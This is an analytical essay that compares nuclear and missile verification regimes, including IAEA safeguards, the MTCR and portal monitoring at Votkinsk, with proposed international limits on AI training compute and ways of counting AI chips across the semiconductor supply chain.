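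The warning time is based on the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built its secret workshops, practised with substitute metals, and made and tested the other components. The table compares these estimates with the timeliness goals that Cochran quotes from an earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary.

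| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in fresh compounds such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

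Inspectors need both numbers because a state can cheat slowly or quickly. They check the records for a whole accounting period in case someone has removed a significant quantity a little at a time. They also make more frequent checks in case someone has taken it all at once.

Critics say that the IAEA's quantities are too high. Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reports the group's proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, which would lower the plutonium figure from 8 kg to 1 kg. The group estimates that a maker with little technical skill needs 6 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton weapon, about the size of the Nagasaki bomb, and that a very skilled maker needs 3 kg. For the less skilled maker, 8 kg is only a third too high, before any allowance for losses. By the same estimates, 1 kg is enough only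 for a very skilled maker building a one-kiloton weapon. The right figure therefore depends on which weapon and which maker the inspectors have in mind.

The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary, according to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025). If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so its members treat any change as a political question.

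A lower significant quantity could also be too small to distinguish from measurement error. Cochran puts the usual discrepancy in the accounts of a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, at 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium processed. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1 per cent of it plutonium, processes 800 kg of plutonium and would typically have a discrepancy of 4 to 8 kg. That is at most one significant quantity today, but it would be four to eight if the significant quantity were 1 kg. Inspectors at such a plant could not meet the stricter goal by material measurements alone.

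Cochran's criticism of the timeliness goals is harder to answer. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of plutonium metal within one month, although it estimates that a state could turn the metal into weapon parts in seven to ten days. That estimate looks realistic, since Cochran calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The IAEA's estimate assumes that the state has prepared everything in advance, so a less prepared state would take longer. But even if the IAEA detected a diversion immediately, there would be too little time for its staff to report to its board and for the board to go to the Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to work. Cochran adds that limited resources and resistant member states keep actual inspections below the goals. Safeguards on metal can therefore deter a state that fears exposure, but they can't give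 other governments time to intervene if deterrence fails.

### Missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has a unit and a limit but no warning time. Seven governments founded it in April 1987, and it had 35 members by 2021. The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding among states, with no binding obligations. Its members agree to restrict exports to deny others the technology, and it has no inspectors who would have to detect a violation in time.

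The limit applies to any rocket or drone that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, the regime's founders took 500 kg as the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and 300 km as the shortest distance for a strategic strike.

MTCR members divide controlled goods into two categories. Category I contains complete rockets and drones above the range and payload thresholds, their major subsystems, such as stages, engines, guidance sets and re-entry vehicles, and the plants that make them. The guidelines call for "a strong presumption to deny" these exports whatever their purpose, and members do not authorise exports of Category I production plants. Category II covers propellants, materials, instruments and other components, most of which have civilian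 uses, along with complete systems that reach 300 km with a lighter payload. Members judge these exports case by case. A larger product that contains a Category I engine also counts as Category I, unless nobody could remove or copy the engine.

A limit with two numbers invites a seller to stay under one of them. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) therefore tells governments to consider how a rocket's owner could trade payload for range. Suppose that a rocket has 500 kg of structure and 1,200 kg of propellant, which leaves the engine at 2,200 metres per second. If we ignore air resistance, the pull of gravity during the burn and the curvature of the earth, its final speed *v* and range *R* are

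*v* = 2,200 × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁) and *R* = *v*² / *g*,

where *m*₀ is the mass at launch, *m*₁ is the mass once the propellant has gone, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With a 300 kg payload the rocket travels about 410 km. A seller could advertise it at that payload and claim that it falls below the 500 kg line. With 500 kg on board, the same rocket still travels about 307 km, which puts it in Category I.

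The annex also defines range and payload so that a seller can't adjust them on paper. Range is the greatest distance the design allows with full tanks, on the best trajectory and without wind, regardless of any limits the operator claims to observe. For a ballistic missile with a separating re-entry vehicle, payload includes the vehicle, its decoys and its supporting structures as well as the explosive.

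The regime's record is mixed. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq gave up their joint Condor II missile, and Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan shelved or ended missile or space-launcher programmes. The Arms Control Association lists these among the regime's reputed successes, but some of these countries also faced other pressures, so the regime's contribution is uncertain. India, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan all deployed missiles with ranges above 1,000 km, with varying amounts of foreign help. Range limits for particular states have also changed for political reasons. South Korea accepted a limit of 180 km in 1979, and Washington later agreed to raise it to 300 km and then 800 km.

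The MTCR's unit of count, payload and range, was a stand-in for the ability to deliver a nuclear warhead, but by the 2010s large surveillance drones also met both thresholds. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would stop applying the strict Category I restriction to drones that fly slower than 800 km per hour, which freed the Predator and Reaper for export. A US official defended the change in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, calling the MTCR "gravely out of date" for many such aircraft. President Biden later gave officials more freedom to approve Category I exports to partners with strong export controls, though not exports of complete factories, according to *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* by the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes much further, arguing that Washington should use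 missile exports as a policy tool instead of presuming against them. Redefining the unit would not settle that argument, because it is about which countries to arm.

A separate criticism is that newer manufacturing has made the controls ineffective. *Intangible Threats* (Montiel 2025), an opinion piece by a graduate student, blames 3D printing, artificial intelligence and the spread of technical knowledge, and proposes a third MTCR category for expertise. According to the Federation of American Scientists, digital tools cannot make a complete missile but can make many of its key parts, so a state new to missile-making might only have to assemble them. SIPRI finds that manufacturers are printing a growing range of missile and drone components.

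Defenders can reply that the members have discussed additive manufacturing since at least 2013. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Additive Manufacturing Fact Sheet* (2023) describes continuing work to keep up with it, but this shows effort more than success. Montiel's own evidence supports the defenders better. He concedes that reliable long-range missiles remain technically demanding and that a recipient of blueprints would still lack expertise, infrastructure and materials. One of his main examples is a Chinese shipment to Iran of ammonium perchlorate, a bulk chemical for solid rocket fuel. Such chemicals are not printed, and the annex already covers them. Printing probably weakens the controls on Category II components more than those on whole rockets and propellant.

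### Thresholds proposed for AI

For AI, the usual unit is the total number of operations in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements on AI. Four focus on verification methods and do not set a limit. The four that set a limit are the "pause button" (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Some also limit processing speed, in FLOP per second. Above the lower thresholds in the table, a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring.

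| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Speed prohibited above | Training regulated above | Speed regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | None | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

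The training-run sizes that the proposals would prohibit differ by a factor of 1,000, whereas the figures in the plutonium dispute differ by a factor of eight at most. Physicists can calculate how much plutonium a given bomb needs, but there is no equivalent calculation for how many operations make a model dangerous. The proposals also have different purposes. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt progress towards AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task while keeping existing systems in use. They therefore set the limit for new training runs well below the size of those that produced the leading models of 2025.

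### From operations to chips and megawatts

Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but they can't see a FLOP. To convert between them, let *n* be the number of chips, *s* the peak speed of each, *u* the fraction of that speed that the run achieves, and *t* its length in seconds. The total compute *C* is then

*C* = *n* × *s* × *u* × *t*.

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Dividing a compute threshold by this figure gives the number of chips needed to reach it in that time. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW, or 1 kW per chip.

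| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Time with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | 290 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | 7.9 years |

These figures are approximate. A developer who runs chips at only 30 per cent of peak speed needs a third more of them, and newer chips each do more work, so negotiators would count in H100-equivalents. But these corrections are small compared with the differences between the proposals. To enforce a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors would look for sites that draw as much power as a large industrial plant. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the equipment would fit in about three shipping containers and be much harder to find.

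The formula also shows that a violator can use fewer chips by running them for longer. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, which could be 29,000 chips for ten days or 290 chips for almost three years. A very fast run requires huge numbers of chips to exchange data without delay, and a very slow one may be obsolete before it finishes. Within those practical limits, counting chips alone cannot enforce a limit on total FLOP.

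### Warning time for a training run

A speed limit helps because it sets a minimum duration for any forbidden run. If the limit *L* refers to peak speed and the run achieves 40 per cent of it, a run of *C* FLOP takes at least *C* / (0.4 × *L*) seconds. Under the limits of Miotti and colleagues, one site would need 7.9 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so a site that obeyed it could finish in about 290 days. Both proposals prohibit the same training run, but the lower speed limit gives inspectors much more time to find it.

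Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site, though they would not ban speed itself. A cluster of that size would need five years to reach their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But a violator could link 18 such clusters, each legal on its own, and reach the limit in about 100 days if the links were fast enough. The chips would cost about $9 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025. Inspectors would therefore have to watch for large sites and for coordination between small ones.

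Large declared sites have the opposite problem. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, so monthly visits, the goal for plutonium, would be useless there. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices for them.

AI also has no conversion time. A state that has diverted plutonium metal still needs a week or more to shape it into bomb parts, whereas a trained model is usable as soon as the training run ends. Inspectors must therefore detect a forbidden run early enough for somebody to stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response open. Cochran's criticism of nuclear safeguards concerned this interval between the alarm and the response, which would be even shorter for a run of a few days.

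### Deciding which chips count

Before counting chips, the parties must decide which ones are powerful enough to include in the count. US export rules set such a threshold, although their purpose is to deny access to chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then designed versions for China with slower connections and nearly the same arithmetic speed. These versions avoided the restriction because they met only one of its two conditions, just as the rocket seller avoids a two-part limit by staying below 500 kg.

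In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test. Its main measure became total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Many chips can work twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by length stops a seller from changing the score by choosing a different format. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 16,000. The department set the main threshold at 4,800. It also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, so that sellers could not avoid the threshold by supplying many small chips in place of a large one.

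A treaty could use this measure to define which chips count, but it would still need a separate limit on how many such chips a party may hold or what it may do with them. The score measures what a chip can do in a second, not the size of the buyer's cluster or the length of its training runs.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

All of these limits depend on training compute being a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that it is a poor guide. The relationship between compute and capability is uncertain and keeps changing, because better data and methods let developers get more from smaller training runs. A fixed threshold therefore becomes less effective over time.

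Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. In post-training, they train the finished model further, for instance on worked problems, often with much less compute than the original run. They can also use more compute at inference, which a limit on training does not count, by letting the model reason at length before it answers. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce each word or part of a word. If it writes 100,000 of these instead of 1,000 before answering, it uses 100 times as much compute, but one H100 at 40 per cent of peak speed could still do the work in under a minute.

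The proposals deal with post-training better than with inference. Scher and colleagues would prohibit post-training above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of their main limit. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for changes that increase a model's capabilities, however much compute those changes use. A limit on training FLOP can't restrict inference, but a limit on chips or processing speed can, because training and inference use the same chips. This is a good reason to limit hardware as well as training runs. Neither kind of limit stops researchers from finding better algorithms, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research, though such restrictions are far harder to verify than a count of machines.

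In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before starting it, and a regulator can use that number to pick out the few models that deserve closer examination. Tests of what those models can do would then determine which precautions to require. On this view, the number needs to be easy to measure and roughly right.

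That is a convincing defence of the lower thresholds in the table, above which a developer must accept a licence or monitoring. It is a weaker defence of the prohibitions. Examining a harmless large model takes a regulator some time, but banning it prevents whatever good it would have done, and no later test can correct the mistake. Even a threshold used only as a filter fails if a dangerous model falls below it. Scher and colleagues' regulated threshold of 10²² FLOP makes this much less likely than Miotti and Aguirre's 10²⁵, but it would require authorities to review training runs that three H100s could complete in 100 days.

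## Counting at the factory: missile plants and chip fabs

A limit on new missiles or chips means little unless someone counts how many leave the factory. The factory gate is a convenient place to count because everything the plant makes must pass through it once and can go anywhere afterwards. In portal monitoring, inspectors live beside a plant and continuously check everything leaving it that is large enough to hold a restricted item. American inspectors did this outside a Soviet, later Russian, missile plant from 1988 to 2009.

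### Two missiles from one plant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It also banned their production, which was awkward to verify because the Soviet Union intended to keep making the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like the banned SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads, while the SS-25 was an intercontinental missile with one warhead and a range of 10,500 km. The Soviets had assembled both at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 km from Moscow.

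According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history from the American inspection agency, the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar railcars, inside canisters of similar size and weight. The SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 m long, while the SS-25 had three, the second 3.07 m long. Inspectors therefore had to detect a 20 cm difference inside a sealed canister, which no satellite could do.

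The United States made nothing that resembled its own banned missiles, so it had no equivalent of Votkinsk to offer. For reciprocity, it let Soviet inspectors monitor a Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II until 1987. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. On 2 July 1988, 24 Americans started work at Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna. They could patrol the fence but not enter the plant. If the Soviet Union went twelve months without assembling lookalike missiles at any time after the second year, both sides would lose the right to monitor.

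### What happened at the gate

Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, a shipment at Votkinsk was large enough to matter if it was big and heavy enough to contain a banned ballistic missile or the longest stage of one.

1. Soviet officials declared any such shipment before it reached the gate and stated whether it held a missile or stage of that size.
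2. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light, it could leave.
3. If a large vehicle supposedly held no missile, Soviet officials had to demonstrate this, for instance by letting inspectors look inside.
4. If it did hold a missile, inspectors could weigh and measure the canister and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could also look inside an open canister, though the missile had to stay in it.

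The plant could have no more than two other exits, with sensors at each, and aircraft could not land inside the fence except in an emergency.

The size test kept the inspectors' work manageable. The Federation of American Scientists reports that 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left Magna each week, but Soviet inspectors had to examine closely only cargo as large as a Pershing II first stage, which was 3.68 m long and 1.02 m in diameter. They checked the size with a tape measure and a fixed rod. In 1989 the two governments reduced the length threshold to 3.25 m.

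Opening eight canisters a year was more useful for deterring a production programme than for catching a single banned missile. If a plant ships 80 canisters a year and one contains a banned missile, inspectors who open eight at random have a one-in-ten chance of finding it. If ten contain banned missiles, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 67 per cent. For most of the first two years, inspectors at Votkinsk relied heavily on these openings because their X-ray machine was not yet working.

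### The quarrel over X-rays

At Votkinsk, a cable pulled the railcar through a building that housed a machine called CargoScan. An accelerator sent X-rays through the canister, and detectors on the far side recorded the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. The system scanned only selected parts of the rocket motor. DeVolpi (1989), in *Arms Control Treaty Verification*, described the principle that such instruments follow. A treaty should allow an image good enough for the agreed purpose "but no better", because a sharper one would expose details of the weapon that the inspected country had not agreed to show.

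Washington considered CargoScan essential, but technicians installed its last component only in January 1990. In February Soviet officials objected to the storage of data on magnetic tape, the procedures for joint operation and the safety of the X-rays. On 1 March they declared that a railcar held a missile and would not let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building under constant American watch. On 9 March the Soviet officials took it out, and two more missile cars left the same day without a scan.

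The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared a violation of US rights and asked the Soviet side to open the first canister, which it did. James Baker, the secretary of state, protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedure, and CargoScan was running by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That account comes from the American side, so it may not present the Soviet complaints fairly. The episode still shows the value of having several ways to check the same object, because inspectors could measure the canister and look inside when the machine was unavailable.

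### Telling the missiles apart in the field

Inspectors also used radiation measurements to distinguish the SS-20 from the SS-25, but at missile bases instead of the factory gate. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases, and American negotiators feared that a canister on an SS-25 launcher might conceal an SS-20. Warheads emit fast neutrons, and the SS-20's three warheads produce a different pattern from the SS-25's single warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the method.

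In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base of each type and took benchmark readings, which Soviet escorts confirmed. At later inspections, the team measured neutrons from outside each canister and compared the result with the benchmark. If the two differed by more than 50 per cent, the Soviet side had to open the canister; otherwise, the missile counted as permitted. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings. This was sensible, because an SS-20 with only one warhead might have passed the neutron test.

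The 50 per cent tolerance was enough because inspectors only had to tell one warhead from three. A more precise measurement could have revealed something about the warhead's design.

### From checking for zero to keeping a count

The INF Treaty allowed no new SS-20s, so inspectors were looking for a single forbidden object. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited long-range missiles without banning them all, so its inspectors had to keep a running total. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* describes how they did this. The inspected side declared each large item at least 30 minutes before it reached the gate. For mobile missiles, inspectors could read a unique identifier on every launch canister, which let them recognise the same missile later.

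Under START, inspectors could check a large container more thoroughly if officials said it held no missile than if they said it held one. For a canister declared to hold a missile, inspectors could only look at the outside, measure it and read its number. If officials said that a large container held no missile, they had to prove it by letting inspectors measure it, open it or take an image. This was logical because a state under a ceiling gains nothing by declaring missiles it doesn't have, but does gain by getting a missile past the gate as something else.

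START permitted monitoring at two former Soviet plants and one American plant, Thiokol's in Promontory, Utah, which assembled Peacekeeper missiles. Russia never used its right to station inspectors at Promontory. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that right expired in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped producing the Peacekeeper.

### What the gate could not show

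Inspectors at a factory gate can count only the missiles that leave after they arrive. For missiles that left Votkinsk before July 1988, the United States had to rely on Soviet declarations, inspections of bases and its own intelligence. The INF Treaty also let each side monitor just one plant, so the inspectors could not have seen missiles assembled at another factory.

The gate rules at Votkinsk also depended on the type of weapon. They covered ballistic missiles and their longest stages. The United States later accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a cruise missile, the 9M729. The rules would not have applied to it even if it had come from Votkinsk, and the right to monitor under the treaty had ended in 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), Washington gave Moscow the names of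 companies involved and the coordinates of test flights, which is the kind of evidence an intelligence service collects.

### Why the inspectors left

American inspectors left Votkinsk on 4 December 2009, the day before START expired. Washington wanted monitoring to continue under the next treaty, New START, because the plant made all of Russia's intercontinental missiles. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) cited an anonymous source close to the talks, who said Moscow objected because Russian inspectors had not monitored an American plant since 2001. The arrangement was indeed one-sided. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Russia had built dozens of missiles since START monitoring began, while the United States was no longer making new long-range missiles.

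Both governments also wanted a simpler and cheaper regime that interfered less with military operations, according to the Congressional Research Service. New START therefore has no permanent monitoring of factories. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* reports that each side instead had to notify the other within 48 hours when a limited item left a production plant. A report from the factory's owner thus replaced an observer at the gate, and other inspections could only partly check that report. A speaker in the Congressional Record called it alarming that Washington would lose its observers at the Votkinsk gates just as Russia prepared a new mobile missile with several warheads.

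Portal monitoring at Votkinsk ended for political reasons more than technical ones. It had become a one-sided inspection of Russia, and Russia had no strong reason to renew it. Stationing inspectors at chip plants would likely face the same problem wherever one side manufactures much more than the other.

### Why a fab needs a different test

Chips are much easier to smuggle out of a factory than missile stages. An H100 begins as a die, an 814 mm² rectangle of silicon, and a standard 300 mm wafer holds about 60 of them. Fabs move wafers in sealed boxes of 25 that a worker can lift, so one box holds about 1,500 dies. Even if a third are faulty, the remaining 1,000 are more than three times the 290 needed to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. A rule that exempts small packages would therefore exempt almost everything inspectors need to check.

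Before the dies in that box can be used for training, they need memory, packaging, testing and a server, and inspectors can count again at each step. Chip production is concentrated in a few companies, according to the draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips are made with its five-nanometre family of processes, which probably only two or three plants support. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the main ones being SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

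| Station | Main producers | What inspectors would count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Machines made, delivered and still in place | The same machine makes phone chips |
| Processor wafers | Mostly TSMC | Wafers and dies, including rejects | Output depends on secret yields |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks shipped to each packager | The number of stacks per chip varies by design |
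| Advanced packaging | TSMC and a few contractors | Dies and stacks in, packages and scrap out | A new packaging line is easier to build than a fab |
| Final test | Packagers and test contractors | Individual chips and their serial numbers | Good chips could be reported as failures |
| Server assembly and shipment | Many electronics firms | Servers, racks and the chips inside | Sites are numerous and easy to add |

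### Bounding output from the machines

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines are easy to count because ASML has sold only a few dozen a year, each is about the size of a bus, and ASML has to send engineers to maintain them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors use a fab's number of lithography machines, or its floor area, to put an upper bound on its output.

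A rough calculation shows how loose that bound is. Suppose one machine exposes 160 wafers an hour and runs 80 per cent of the time, which is about 92,000 exposures in a 30-day month. If each wafer needs 14 exposures on such a machine, the machine can support almost 6,600 finished wafers a month, or nearly 400,000 dies the size of an H100's. A fab that secretly used a tenth of that machine's time for AI chips could produce close to 40,000 dies a month without changing the machine count. Inspectors can use the bound to rule out large claims and estimate how fast a state could expand, but not to determine what the plant made last month.

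Counting wafers is more informative, but inspectors then need to know the yield, the fraction of dies that work. Fabs guard this number closely because it reveals their costs and how well their process runs. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 AI wafers a month, with 600,000 dies on them. If inspectors misjudge the yield by only five percentage points, their count will be off by 30,000 chips a month, about enough to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Measurement error causes a similar problem at plants that reprocess nuclear fuel.

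Inspectors can avoid estimating the yield if they count the rejects as well. For any month,

dies made = chips packaged + dies rejected + increase in unpackaged stock.

The plant would have to keep its faulty dies until inspectors saw them destroyed. This is tedious, but inspectors could then check a claimed yield of 67 per cent by confirming that the other 200,000 dies were in storage.

### Where the count is best

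The best place to count new AI chips is probably packaging and final test, where a plant joins each processor to its memory and tests the finished chip, which can then be numbered. Inspectors can count chips directly there instead of inferring a quantity from floor area or machine hours. They can also check the packager's count against records of high-bandwidth memory stacks kept by a different company, usually in a different country. Each H100 uses five active stacks, so a packager that declares 400,000 H100s should have used 2 million, apart from spoiled stacks and changes in inventory. If it hid 30,000 more chips by reporting their processors as scrap, it would still need another 150,000 stacks.

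The two sets of records are not completely independent. A government that controlled both companies could order them to falsify their records, and designers can change how many stacks a chip uses. But falsifying two matching accounts is harder than falsifying one. START inspectors got a similar benefit from recording missiles at the factory and seeing them again at a base.

The size test becomes useful again at the server stage. A modern rack with 72 AI chips weighs more than a tonne, so inspectors at a gate could weigh and open racks much as their predecessors did with railcars. But individual chips may already have left by another route, so inspectors should assign each chip a unique ID when it is tested and use the server plant as a second check. The ID also helps track chips after sale, which a factory count does not do.

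### What the proposals ask for

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, and a covert site may be hard to find. The supply chain is narrow and closer to the activity that the agreement limits. Inspectors would first locate the chips, through declarations and visits or by monitoring fabs, and then keep them under watch. Interviews with staff could also help check claims about production. The plan assumes rather than shows that governments would want an agreement badly enough to grant this access.

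The draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It would begin monitoring with the production of memory and processor dies, the production steps that follow, and key equipment such as ASML's machines. Sales of chips to members would have a presumption of approval, but sales of manufacturing equipment would not, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a fab can produce chips for many. The drafters particularly worry about a state that joins, builds up a supply chain and then withdraws. Non-members could buy neither chips nor equipment, which gives states a reason to join.

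The drafters suggest banning the production of all new AI chips if monitoring production or preventing smuggling proves impossible. Inspectors would then not need a precise count, because any new AI chip would be evidence of a violation, as any new SS-20 was. But they would still have to visit fabs to check that the fabs were making only other kinds of chips. A ban would also sacrifice the peaceful uses of AI chips, which is a lot to give up for easier inspection.

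Wasil and colleagues ask for more access inside the fab. Inspectors, who could stay permanently, would look for lithography machines. If the parties agreed to build monitoring devices into chips, inspectors could also take samples halfway through production to check for the devices. Wasil and colleagues identify hidden manufacturing capacity as the weakness, since even a permanent inspector at a declared plant would not see it.

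### Phone chips and trade secrets

TSMC uses closely related processes for phone, server and AI chips, so a count of all its wafers would mostly be a count of permitted products. The INF inspectors had a similar problem at Votkinsk and solved it by finding a difference they could measure from outside. Chips also differ measurably, since a phone processor is about 100 square millimetres and a wafer holds more than 600 of them, compared with about 60 AI chips. A camera could count the rectangles on a wafer without resolving any circuits, which fits DeVolpi's rule that the image should be no better than it needs to be.

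Die size alone would not reliably identify AI chips for long. Some gaming and server chips are also large, and an engineer can build an AI processor from several small dies. *If Anyone Builds It* relies on features that are harder to do without, such as a large amount of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. It describes these as a snapshot that would need updating as designs change. The memory is easy to recognise once the chip is packaged, which is another reason to put inspectors where chips are packaged.

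Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle to sampling inside the fab than to counting at packaging. A fab's most valuable knowledge is how it makes circuits, and an inspector who walked the production line could learn some of it. Inspectors at the packaging plant would learn how many chips a company makes, for which customers and with how many failures. Competitors would value these numbers but could not build a fab from them. The American and Soviet inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna never entered the plants they watched, and a chip agreement could likewise keep foreign inspectors out of the clean room.

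Another risk is that the real customer is hidden. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a die from TSMC, one of the most closely watched companies in the supply chain. American rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. A correct production count would have included the die but listed it under the wrong customer's name.

### A second supply chain in China

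The station-by-station scheme assumes that almost every advanced chip passes through Taiwan, which is becoming less true. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes advanced processors by exposing wafers repeatedly on older machines that don't use extreme-ultraviolet light. This method is slower and wastes more chips, but a count of extreme-ultraviolet machines would miss Chinese AI chips entirely.

Estimates of China's AI chip output vary, and many come from people with an interest in the answer. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending those controls, so he had a reason to prefer a low number. Huawei's main chip then, the Ascend 910C, has about four fifths of an H100's rated speed, so 200,000 of them equal about 160,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they could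 perform about 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is 55 times the limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and about half the 10²⁷ FLOP that Miotti, Aguirre and their colleagues would prohibit. However, Huawei sells its chips to many customers, and linking all the chips in one run would be very difficult. Its output has probably also grown since 2025.

Memory was a tighter constraint at that point. The United States had restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and a year later the Chinese memory maker CXMT was still working towards volume production of its own. Lithography was further behind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype lithography machine that generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought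 2030 was more realistic.

This makes the advantage from denial smaller and temporary. Export controls still raise China's costs and limit its output, particularly while memory is short. But they also encourage domestic substitutes, as earlier denial policies did, and each substitute removes a point in the supply chain where outsiders could have counted. American officials can learn a great deal about the chips Nvidia orders from TSMC, but they have to estimate what Huawei orders from SMIC.

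Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls can help verification by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments must agree. This holds as long as China's agreement is not needed. Once China has its own production line, an agreement that omits SMIC, CXMT and their successors would limit every country except China, the rival it was meant to restrain.

Mutual verification would need inspectors in both supply chains. The growth of China's chip industry makes this technically harder, because there would be more plants to cover and some might be secret. It may also make it politically easier, because each side would have real production for the other to inspect, which was no longer true of the United States and Russia by 2009. Beijing could offer access to its packaging plants in return for access to those that supply American companies.

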